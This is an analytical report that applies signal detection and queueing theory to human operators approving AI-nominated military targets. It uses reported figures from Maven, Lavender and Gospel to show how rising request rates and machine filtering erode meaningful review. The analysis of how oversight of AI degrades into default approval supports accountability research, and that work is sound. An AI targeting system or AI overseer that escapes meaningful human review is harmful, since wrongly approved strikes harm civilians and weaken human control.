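# Signal Detection Analysis of Human Approval of Machine-Nominated Targets as Request Rates Rise

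## Approving a nominated target as a signal detection problem

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. It separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person says yes, which a plain count of errors combines. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint signals. Researchers now apply it to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts, baggage screening and factory inspection.

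Signal detection theory also fits the work of a military operator who must approve or reject targets that a machine proposes. An automated system sifts surveillance data and sends the operator one proposed target, called a nomination. The operator sees some of the evidence behind it, such as an image and a short account of why the system selected the object, and then approves or rejects it. A nomination is valid if the system has identified the object correctly and the rules in force allow an attack on it. Otherwise it is invalid. The operator must judge whether it is valid from the evidence on the screen.

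As the request rate (the number of nominations that reach one operator per hour) climbs, the operator may start to approve whatever arrives. This could happen because the operator can no longer tell valid nominations from invalid ones, or because the operator still can but no longer requires much evidence before approving. Sharper imagery might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

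The vocabulary of signal detection theory grew out of Second World War problems such as whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, brought the approach into psychology by analysing how people detect light signals against a uniformly lit background, and Green and Swets wrote the classic book on the theory in 1966. The theory also applies when the evidence is clear. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, use the example of a person's height: anyone can read "5 feet 6 inches" and still not know whether the person is a man or a woman. Similarly, an operator may see a truck clearly in an image but not know whose it is or what it carries.

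### The four outcomes

Here the signal is always a valid nomination, and "yes" is always approval. Every decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid nomination | Hit | Miss |
| Invalid nomination | Wrong approval | Correct rejection |

The textbook term for a wrong approval is a false alarm. Two rates describe the whole table, because each row adds up to 1. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid nominations that the operator approves. The wrong approval rate, F, is the share of *invalid* nominations that the operator approves. F is easy to confuse with the share of approved strikes that turn out to be mistaken, but that share depends heavily on how many invalid nominations arrived.

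Much of the research on AI oversight instead treats the machine's error as the signal. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed signal detection theory as a framework for such oversight. They reasoned that laws and ethical guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and that an overseer who cannot reliably detect errors will not reduce it. Research should therefore examine the overseer's sensitivity (how well the person detects errors) and response bias (how readily the person reports an error, given some perceived evidence of one), along with whatever in the task, the system or the person affects either.

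Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, and they point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score an overseer's detection of unfairness. Scoring the detection of valid targets also requires a chosen standard, because a target is valid only if the rules in force permit attacking it. An operator who interprets those rules differently from the scorer will appear to have low sensitivity, even if they see every target clearly.

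The convention of treating errors as the signal suits a system that acts unless someone intervenes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a process in which overseers accumulate cues until the evidence warrants an intervention. With a nominated target, the system needs approval before it can act, so approval is scored as the positive response.

Switching conventions reverses the sign of the bias but does not change sensitivity, which can badly mislead a reader who moves between papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another model's recommendations and scored "reject" as the positive response, so negative bias values mean a readiness to reject. As the account attached to each recommendation grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct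 answers to 96%, and its bias became more negative. A reader used to the approval convention would mistake this change for a greater readiness to approve.

### Evidence, threshold and formulas

The model assumes that the operator reduces all the evidence about a target to one number. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of a foggy street, where the sound of footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single strength of evidence that somebody is there. For a nominated target, the evidence might be a silhouette, a location and a pattern of movement.

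That number varies from one nomination to the next. Valid nominations produce higher values on average, but some look weak, and some invalid ones look convincing. The two groups form overlapping bell curves when plotted. The operator sets a threshold and approves every nomination whose evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the valid curve above the threshold, and F is the share of the invalid curve above it.

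*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes an example that applies directly to target approval. The invalid curve has a mean of 0, the valid curve has a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The approval rate is then 0.933 for valid nominations (H) and 0.309 for invalid ones (F). Lowering the threshold raises both rates and raising it lowers both, so approving more valid nominations and fewer invalid ones requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

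We cannot observe the operator's internal evidence directly, but H and F are enough to calculate how far apart the two evidence distributions are and where the operator's criterion lies. The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. We can calculate three measures from z(H) and z(F).

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

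c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

ln β = c · d′

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the means, negative when the operator leans toward approving and positive when the operator leans toward rejecting. The likelihood-ratio threshold, β, is the height of the valid curve divided by the height of the invalid curve at the threshold. With β at 0.37, the operator approves even when a valid nomination is only 0.37 times as likely as an invalid one to produce the evidence.

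If k is the threshold, measured from the mean of the invalid curve, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The neutral point lies at d′/2, so c = k − d′/2, which is the second formula. For normal curves, β is the height of the valid curve at k divided by the height of the invalid curve there, which gives exp(k·d′ − d′²/2), or exp(c·d′). In Stanislaw and Todorov's case, d′ is 2, c is −0.5 and ln β is −1.

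β was historically the more popular measure of bias. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now prefer c, partly because a change in d′ alone changes β but not c. β is still the natural scale for working out where to set the threshold, because the best position depends on the odds that a nomination is valid and on how serious each of the two errors is. Notation for c also varies. Landy measures it from the mean of the invalid curve, so a fairly lenient operator can have a positive c in Landy's notation.

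Plotting H against F as the operator's threshold moves from very strict to very lenient traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the operator approves nothing, to the top right, where the operator approves everything. A larger d′ bows the curve further toward the upper left, and a d′ of zero gives the diagonal, where H equals F. Once d′ fixes the curve, c determines the operator's position on it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen valid nomination looks stronger to the operator than a randomly chosen invalid one.

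d′ depends on the evidence on the screen as well as on the person judging it. O'Brien and Feldman ran an experiment in which people judged from four gauges whether a system was working normally. Each gauge alone supported a d′ of 0.649. The d′ available from independent sources of equal quality grows with the square root of their number, so the four gauges together supported twice that, 1.298, though O'Brien and Feldman warn that people in practice often fall short of such predictions. With only two gauges, the same people could do no better than about 0.92.

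The machine that nominates targets has its own sensitivity and threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) assigns separate pairs of these values to the human and the automated module, which both sort entities into legitimate targets and noise. From here on, d′ and c describe only the operator.

### Three operators

Suppose a system sends 100 nominations, of which 90 are valid and 10 are invalid. The validity rate, the share of nominations that are valid, is 0.9. Three operators each review the same 100 nominations. The counts below are long-run averages, so some are fractions.

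| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| d′ | 2.17 | 2.07 | 1.39 |
| c | −0.56 | −1.29 | −0.95 |
| Invalid nominations approved (of 10) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Valid nominations rejected (of 90) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 93.1% | 89.5% |

B approves twice as many invalid targets as A but has a higher accuracy score. Valid nominations outnumber invalid ones nine to one, so B's 3.6 extra hits outweigh its 3 fewer correct rejections. An operator who approved all 100 nominations without reviewing them would score 90%, higher than C. Accuracy is close to useless as a safety measure when most nominations are valid, because it weights wrongly approved and wrongly withheld strikes equally.

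B and C have the same wrong approval rate (F = 0.60) for different reasons. If A relaxed the threshold until F reached 0.60, A's hit rate would rise to about 0.992, almost the same as B's. B therefore distinguishes valid from invalid nominations nearly as well as A but requires less evidence to approve them. C has also become lenient, but approves only 95% of valid nominations at the same F, so C's two curves must overlap more.

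The difference matters when someone tries to fix the problem. If told to be stricter, B could bring F back down to 0.30 and still approve 94% of valid nominations, whereas C would have to reject nearly one in five valid nominations to reach 0.30. A commander who saw C's result might well conclude that being stricter means losing too many valid nominations, when C needs better evidence or more time to examine it.

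Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a pattern like the one between A and B in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold, c, did. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for those who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no more resistant to the shift in threshold.

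The baseline c in that experiment was 1.16, so even the participants who shifted stayed on the cautious side of neutral. The AI could advise yes or no, whereas a system that nominates targets only recommends yes, so any tendency to follow its advice makes approval more likely.

People can be biased against a machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) adopts Langer and colleagues' framework but counts following correct advice as the hit, so its signs match the approval convention. It pools ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Treating those as H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates poor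 discrimination and a bias against the advice. The result probably applies only in part to target approval, because these people had already formed their own judgment, and an operator who first encounters a target as a nomination usually has not.

### Where the formulas mislead

The claim that d′ is free of bias assumes that both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal standard deviations as particularly suspect. There is some reason to doubt it for targets too, since nominations can be invalid in different ways (the wrong person, an out-of-date location, a protected building), some much easier to spot than others.

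When the valid and invalid curves have different spreads, moving the threshold changes the computed d′ even if the operator's ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones stays the same. Suppose the valid curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, against 0 and 1 for the invalid curve. With a threshold at 0.5, H is 0.95, F is 0.31, and the computed d′ is 2.17. Lowering the threshold to −0.25 raises F to 0.60 and reduces the computed d′ to 1.92, so an analyst would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity. If the invalid curve is the wider one, lowering the threshold raises the computed d′ instead. Unequal spreads could explain the entire small gap between A and B, because a valid curve about 14% wider than the invalid one would put both operators on the same ROC curve.

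One pair of H and F is not enough to tell whether the spreads are equal. The usual solution is to ask for a graded rating, for instance from 1 (certainly invalid) to 6 (certainly valid), instead of a yes or no. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings acts as a separate threshold, so six ratings give five points on the ROC curve. The shape of the curve shows whether the spreads are equal.

A second assumption, which gets less attention but may matter more under load, is that the operator applies one threshold to every nomination. Suppose A judges half of them with the usual care and approves the other half without examining them. H becomes 0.975 and F becomes 0.65, and the formulas give a d′ of 1.57 and a c of −1.17. The calculated sensitivity falls by more than a quarter, even though A's sensitivity on the nominations actually examined has not changed. In any experiment that finds a lower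 d′ at a higher request rate, unexamined approvals could explain the drop unless the experimenter also recorded which items people looked at.

### Approving by default

Approving by default means approving almost every nomination regardless of the evidence, so F rises toward H and both approach 1. The term describes behaviour without specifying its cause. An operator may have lowered the threshold with sensitivity intact, lost the ability to discriminate while remaining inclined to approve, or stopped looking at the evidence.

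This is the top right corner of the ROC plot, where all the curves meet, so the cause is hard to determine from the record. An operator with A's sensitivity who approves 95% of invalid nominations would approve about 99.99% of valid ones. Over a hundred decisions, that operator's log would look much the same as the log of an operator with no sensitivity who approves 99% of everything.

A high approval rate does not establish that an operator approves by default either. When 90 of 100 nominations are valid, a perfect operator approves 90, while A approves 88.5 on average and B approves 95.1. If 98 were valid, a perfect operator would approve 98 and could appear to be approving by default. Diagnosing default approval requires estimating F, which in turn requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge, obtained independently of the operator, of which nominations were invalid.

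Even with ground truth, d′ and c can't be computed directly when H or F is exactly 1, because its z value is infinite. Analysts must first adjust the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared two common adjustments by simulation. One of them, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four cells of the outcome table. Suppose someone approved all hundred nominations, 90 valid and 10 invalid, without reading any. The adjusted rates are 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, which give a c of −2.12 and a d′ of 0.85. The d′ is above zero only because there are more valid than invalid nominations, which pushes the adjusted H closer to 1 than the adjusted F; with fifty of each, it would be zero.

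## How many nominations reach an operator, and how long each one gets

An operator's workload depends on the request rate and on how long a proper review takes. Published figures on AI-assisted targeting rarely include either number. They usually count the targets that a machine generated or that forces struck. Neither count measures how many targets a person reviewed, because some generated targets can go unreviewed, and forces can strike an approved target months later or never.

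### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets for people to check. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, a user can select a marked target, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen.

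The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises before the 2026 war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting each target chosen or dismissed as a decision. The hourly figure is one of the few public numbers on target review, but it was a goal and not a measurement.

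If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each person would make 50 an hour, with 72 seconds for each. But a targeting cell also needs people to find targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage. If only five of the 20 made the decisions, they would have 18 seconds for each. Probasco withheld operational details because the military still uses the system, so the real division of labour is unclear.

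The numbers from the war are much larger. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. In May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the total had passed 13,000 targets. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) also reports over 13,000, but it counts strikes, over a 39-day campaign. One target can take several strikes, so the matching totals suggest that someone used "targets" and "strikes" interchangeably. Either way, the average is about 330 a day, or 14 an hour across the whole force.

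Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a news item based on an extract from the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, gives a still larger figure. It reports that US forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once the system included language models. At 5,000 strikes a day, the whole campaign against Iran would have taken less than three days, so the figure is almost certainly not a count of strikes. CSIS, citing the same book, describes the fivefold gain as an increase in targeting speed, so the 5,000 is more likely to be the number of targets the system could process in a day.

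Even the first-day figure is weak evidence about review time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, but planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so people may have had weeks to examine many of those targets. Manson also cautioned, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that AI may not be the reason for the high count.

### What got faster

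Officials have also described the gains as time saved. Stanley said the military had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting across the Middle East command had gone from weeks to hours. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, as saying that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that information took minutes to reach senior commanders for a decision. None of these figures isolates the time a person spent deciding.

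A process can become much faster without shortening the review. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such tools existed people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, eliminating all the collecting would shrink a one-day process to about 43 minutes and leave the analysis time unchanged. Going from a day to a few seconds would require cutting the analysis too, unless "seconds" refers only to the machine's part of the work.

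Checking the machine's output also takes time that the older process did not need. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make this point about nuclear early warning in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. An AI system might detect a launch sooner, but officials would have to spend some or all of the time gained verifying the alarm. The same trade-off applies to a nominated target, except that an operator under pressure can skip the verification.

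NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in the Iran strikes. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that there was a human in the loop. He may well be right, but a human in the loop could spend anywhere from one second to an hour on each target.

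The issue came up again on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Human Rights Watch, which testified at the hearing, had asked governments in June to keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities (*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Enforcing that would require knowing the request rate and review time for each operator.

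### Gospel, Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel's military used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Much of the public information about them comes from anonymous intelligence personnel who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

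Amoroso and colleagues quote that reporting as describing a rise "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an illustration with the numbers reversed, in which people identify 100 targets a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day. Both versions count targets generated. Shereshevsky stresses that the laws of war permit but do not require attacks on lawful targets, and that armed forces often leave such targets alone, sometimes because they lack the capacity to hit them all.

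One anonymous source said they spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This is one person's account of their own routine, though many retellings make it broader. The source was also describing how long it took to check a single attribute, which would take far less time than judging whether the person was a militant whom the rules allowed the military to attack.

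The Israeli military rejected the reporting when it appeared in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, its information systems were only tools for analysts, and its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described what its directives require and the anonymous source described what happened at one desk.

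Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim on other grounds. In a footnote, they call reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. This would move much of the responsibility from the operator to the commander, but they give no other review time, and a commander who accepts less certainty may also accept a quicker check. The 20 seconds is best treated as a disputed report about one reviewer, not as an average for the whole military.

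If the report is accurate, the number of nominations may not explain why the reviews were so short. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 100 targets in 33 minutes. Lavender may have produced many more than 100 a day, but Amoroso and colleagues point to a different kind of pressure, which they call induced scarcity of time. A source in the targeting division compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. Staff judged this way have a reason to hurry even when the queue is short.

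The figures below come from different stages of targeting. The hourly rates for the daily and campaign figures assume work around the clock.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day, Gaza (Amoroso and colleagues) | Targets generated | 4 |
| Over 13,000 in 39 days, Iran (Foreign Affairs) | Strikes carried out | 14 |
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, Iran (CSIS) | Targets struck | 42 |
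| 5,000 a day, Maven (Hvylya) | Probably processing capacity | 208 |
| 1,000 an hour, US Army goal (Probasco) | Targets chosen or dismissed | 1,000 |

These figures are not request rates, because they don't include the number of people who shared the work. If 1,000 targets arrived in a day and review ran around the clock, a single reviewer would have 86 seconds for each, while ten reviewers dividing the targets among them would have more than 14 minutes.

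### Why queues grow before the operator runs out of time

An operator who must answer every request has at most 60 seconds for each at 60 requests an hour, and at most 20 seconds at 180 an hour. These limits leave no time for breaks, radio calls or a second look.

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time that reviews take up:

ρ = λ · s

Here λ is the request rate and s is the average review time. With 45 requests an hour and one minute for each, the operator is busy for 45 minutes of every hour, so ρ is 0.75.

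A backlog can build up even when ρ is below 1, because requests arrive irregularly and the operator cannot use a quiet spell to review nominations that do not exist yet. The backlog shrinks only in the operator's spare time, which disappears as ρ approaches 1. Suppose each review takes a minute, so the operator can review 60 requests an hour, and ten extra requests arrive at once. If requests normally arrive at 30 an hour, the operator has room for 30 more an hour and clears the extra ten in about 20 minutes. At 57 an hour, there is room for only three more an hour, so clearing them takes over three hours.

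A standard model from queueing theory makes this precise. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review begins is

W = s · ρ / (1 − ρ)

With an average review time of one minute, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
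| 30 | 0.50 | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 3 minutes | 2.3 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 9 minutes | 8.1 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 19 minutes | 18 |
| 59.4 | 0.99 | 99 minutes | 98 |

Going from 54 to 57 requests an hour adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. If every review took exactly a minute, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion. Real waits could well be longer than the model predicts, because nominations probably arrive in batches, such as when the system finishes processing a new set of satellite images.

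Once ρ exceeds 1, the queue keeps growing. An operator who gets 180 nominations an hour and reviews 60 of them falls behind by 120 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 960 nominations are waiting, which is 16 hours of work. Many would be useless by the time they were reviewed, because people and vehicles move.

### Four ways out

When requests arrive faster than an operator can review them, the operator can't give every request a proper review. For example, if 180 requests arrive an hour, a proper review takes one minute, and utilisation is held at 0.9 to keep the queue manageable, one operator can properly review 54 of them.

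The operator can hurry, spending 18 seconds on every nomination, or skip, giving 54 nominations a full minute each and approving the other 126 unread. Hurrying and skipping have different effects on errors, but both average 18 seconds per nomination (ignoring the moment it takes to click). To tell which one is happening, an investigator would need the time spent on each nomination.

Another possibility is to let requests expire. The operator again reviews 54 properly, but the other 126 lapse. Since a nominated target needs approval, a lapsed request has the same effect as a rejection. Operator A from the earlier example, who approves 95% of the valid nominations and 30% of the invalid ones they review, would then approve only 28.5% of all valid nominations and 9% of all invalid ones. Expiry protects people whom the system has wrongly nominated, but it also loses most of the valid targets.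 A commander who measures staff by their output is unlikely to tolerate that for long.

The remaining option is to add reviewers. Three people could cover 180 one-minute reviews an hour with no slack, and a fourth would reduce utilisation to 0.75. The four should draw from one shared queue, where the average wait would be about 30 seconds. If each had a separate queue, the average wait would be three minutes, because one reviewer could sit idle while another fell behind.

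Adding reviewers reduces the staff savings that made the Maven figures famous. To make 1,000 decisions an hour at one minute each, with utilisation at or below 0.9, a cell would need 19 full-time reviewers, almost the entire 20-person cell that Probasco described. At five minutes each it would need 93, which is still far fewer than the 2,000 people used in the Iraq war but nearly five times as many as the corps used.

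## How the machine's own filter shapes what the operator must judge

A commander who can't find more reviewers could make the machine more selective so that it nominates fewer targets. The machine scores each object it detects and nominates only those that score above a threshold. The machine and the operator therefore work as two detectors in series, and the operator never sees the objects the machine filtered out. Moving the machine's threshold changes the number of nominations, the share that are valid, and how closely the invalid ones resemble real targets.

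### Where the validity rate comes from

Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 objects, and 5% of them are valid targets. A machine with a strict threshold nominates 90% of the 50 valid targets and 5% of the 950 other objects. The operator receives 45 valid nominations and 47.5 invalid ones, so 49% of the roughly 93 nominations are valid.

With a looser threshold, the same machine nominates 97% of the real targets and 15% of the other objects. The operator now receives 48.5 valid nominations and 142.5 invalid ones, so only 25% of the 191 are valid. The machine distinguishes targets from other objects about equally well at both settings, with a sensitivity of about 2.9. But the looser threshold adds 95 invalid nominations and only 3.5 valid ones, or about 27 invalid nominations for each additional real target.

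The general formula for the validity rate, v, is

v = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

Here p is the share of objects that are real targets, h is the machine's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate. When real targets are rare, even a small f produces many invalid nominations, because it applies to the large number of objects that are not targets.

| Real targets per 1,000 objects | Machine threshold | Nominations | Valid |
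|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Very strict (h = 0.585, f = 0.0034) | 33 | 90% |
| 50 | Strict (h = 0.90, f = 0.05) | 93 | 49% |
| 50 | Looser (h = 0.97, f = 0.15) | 191 | 25% |
| 10 | Strict | 59 | 15% |
| 200 | Strict | 220 | 82% |

To reach the 90% validity rate used for operators A, B and C, this machine would have to miss about 41% of the real targets when there are 50 per 1,000 objects.

The table also shows why a busy hour is hard to interpret. Loosening the threshold raises the request rate and lowers the validity rate, whereas moving to an area with more real targets raises both. Adding sensors that cover more of the same terrain raises the request rate without changing the validity rate. An operator who approves a larger share of nominations in a busy hour may be responding correctly to a target-rich area, but if the hour was busy because someone loosened the threshold, the share approved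 should have fallen.

If the 1,000 objects arrive within an hour and each review takes a minute, two reviewers can handle the strict machine's output and would be busy 77% of the time. The looser machine's output needs four reviewers. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such arrangements in factories, cockpits and power plants. They found that designers usually set the machine's threshold to suit its own hit and false alarm rates, which is not the best setting for machine and human together. Setting it with the operator's workload in mind could bring large gains. A person can catch the extra errors that a loose threshold lets through only if they have time to look for them.

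### The invalid nominations that get through

The machine discards the invalid objects that score lowest on its scale of resemblance to a target, so the ones that remain are the most misleading. Before filtering, real targets average 2.9 on this scale and invalid objects average 0. Among the objects that pass the strict threshold, the averages are 3.1 and 2.1, so the gap shrinks from 2.9 to about 1.1.

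An operator who judges the same imagery faces something like this narrower gap, but one with a separate source, such as an intercepted radio call that the machine did not use, may not. If errors in the two sources are independent, an object that the machine wrongly nominated is no more likely than any other to mislead the operator.

Suppose Operator A approves 95% of valid objects and 30% of invalid ones when the objects are unfiltered. If A's errors are unrelated to the machine's, those rates also hold for the strict machine's nominations. But suppose A looks at the same imagery as the machine, so that whatever inflates the machine's score also tends to inflate A's impression, with a correlation of 0.5. A would then approve about 72% of the invalid nominations and 97% of the valid ones, with no change in eyesight, effort or threshold.

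| Reviewer of the strict machine's nominations | Valid approved (of 45) | Invalid approved (of 47.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 45 | 47.5 |
| A, with independent evidence | 42.8 | 14.3 |
| A, with evidence correlated at 0.5 | 43.5 | 34 |

An analyst who saw only the last row would calculate a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −1.2, compared with 2.17 and −0.56 on unfiltered objects. The values differ because the machine removed the easy cases, but the analyst would naturally conclude that A had become less discerning and more lenient. Testing people on a random sample of images will overstate how well they perform on real nominations, unless they have evidence that the machine lacks.

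Adding a reviewer is worthwhile only if it does better than tightening the machine's threshold. With independent evidence it does, because the machine alone, with its threshold tightened to produce the same 42.8 hits as A, would let through about 29 invalid targets, twice as many as A does. With correlated evidence, A does no better than the machine, which could match A's 43.5 hits and 34 wrong approvals by itself.

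In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people watch a system for abnormal states with help from an automated alarm, while also doing a tracking task. The alarm and the person monitored independent, partly shared or fully dependent information. Joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

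They are probably closer to target approval too, since the operator often sees the image the machine has just classified. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, rejects the assumption that having a person authorise an attack is enough for a meaningful assessment of its lawfulness, and warns that machine-made target profiles may limit what the operator can work out. The signal detection model supports this worry, but it also implies a remedy, which is to give the reviewer a source the machine did not use.

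### How a nomination should move the operator's threshold

A nomination is evidence that the target is valid, so a sensible operator should consider it. The standard account of how to do so is the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In this model, the operator chooses a threshold after seeing the machine's answer, requiring less evidence to say yes if that answer was "yes" and more if it was "no".

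If both kinds of error cost the same, the best likelihood-ratio threshold after a nomination is

β = (1 − v) / v

For the strict machine, β is about 1.06, so the operator should approve whenever the evidence on the screen favours "valid" even slightly. For the looser machine, β is about 2.9. An operator who moves from the strict machine to the looser one should require a likelihood ratio nearly three times as high before approving, even though the screen may look the same.

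The full model also has a threshold for objects that the machine rejected, but a nomination system does not use it because nobody reviews those objects. The operator therefore sets only one threshold and must know v to set it correctly. An operator who was never told v, or who learned it before someone adjusted the machine, has to guess its value.

In experiments, people generally move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) reviews this tendency, which researchers call "sluggish beta". It appears in factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. People give too little weight to good machines and too much to worthless ones. If operators also adjust too little when a machine's threshold loosens, they will go on approving targets too readily.

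*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Thirty students judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Each had help from two machines that flagged suspected defects with equal sensitivity but different thresholds. The stricter machine's flags were correct 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the looser machine's.

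The ideal threshold (c) after a flag was −1.95 with the stricter machine and −0.4 with the looser one. The students' thresholds averaged −1.0 and −0.1, so they shifted by 0.9 when the ideal shift was about 1.55. But because they had started out too sceptical of the stricter machine, they ended up closer to the ideal with the looser one, and they were not too lenient with either.

This is mildly reassuring evidence that people can notice when a machine has become less selective. But the students had 50 practice trials with each machine and learned after every decision whether they had been right. Operators who approve strikes would rarely get such feedback, and without it there is little reason to expect them to adjust as the students did.

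### How well people combine their judgment with a machine's

A person who uses a machine's advice badly can end up less accurate than the machine alone. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how much people lose by comparing their performance with seven strategies for combining two judgments. Participants decided whether random-dot images contained more orange or blue, alone and with help from a machine that was right 93% of the time and had a sensitivity of 3. Three experiments, with about 40 people in each, varied whether the machine also reported how strong its evidence was and whether people earned points.

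The table lists the strategies from most to least efficient. The last column shows the sensitivity each strategy would have given people minus the sensitivity they achieved, pooled over the three experiments.

| Strategy | How it reaches a decision | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sides' evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sides' evidence equally | +0.92 |
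| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the person's threshold by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Says no only if both say no | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive side | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Adopts the machine's answer 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

The machine raised people's sensitivity by 0.54 on average, but they beat only the coin flip. They did worse even than "best decides", which for most of them would have meant copying the machine every time. They also seem to have ignored the machine's reports of how strong its evidence was, since they did no better with those reports than without them.

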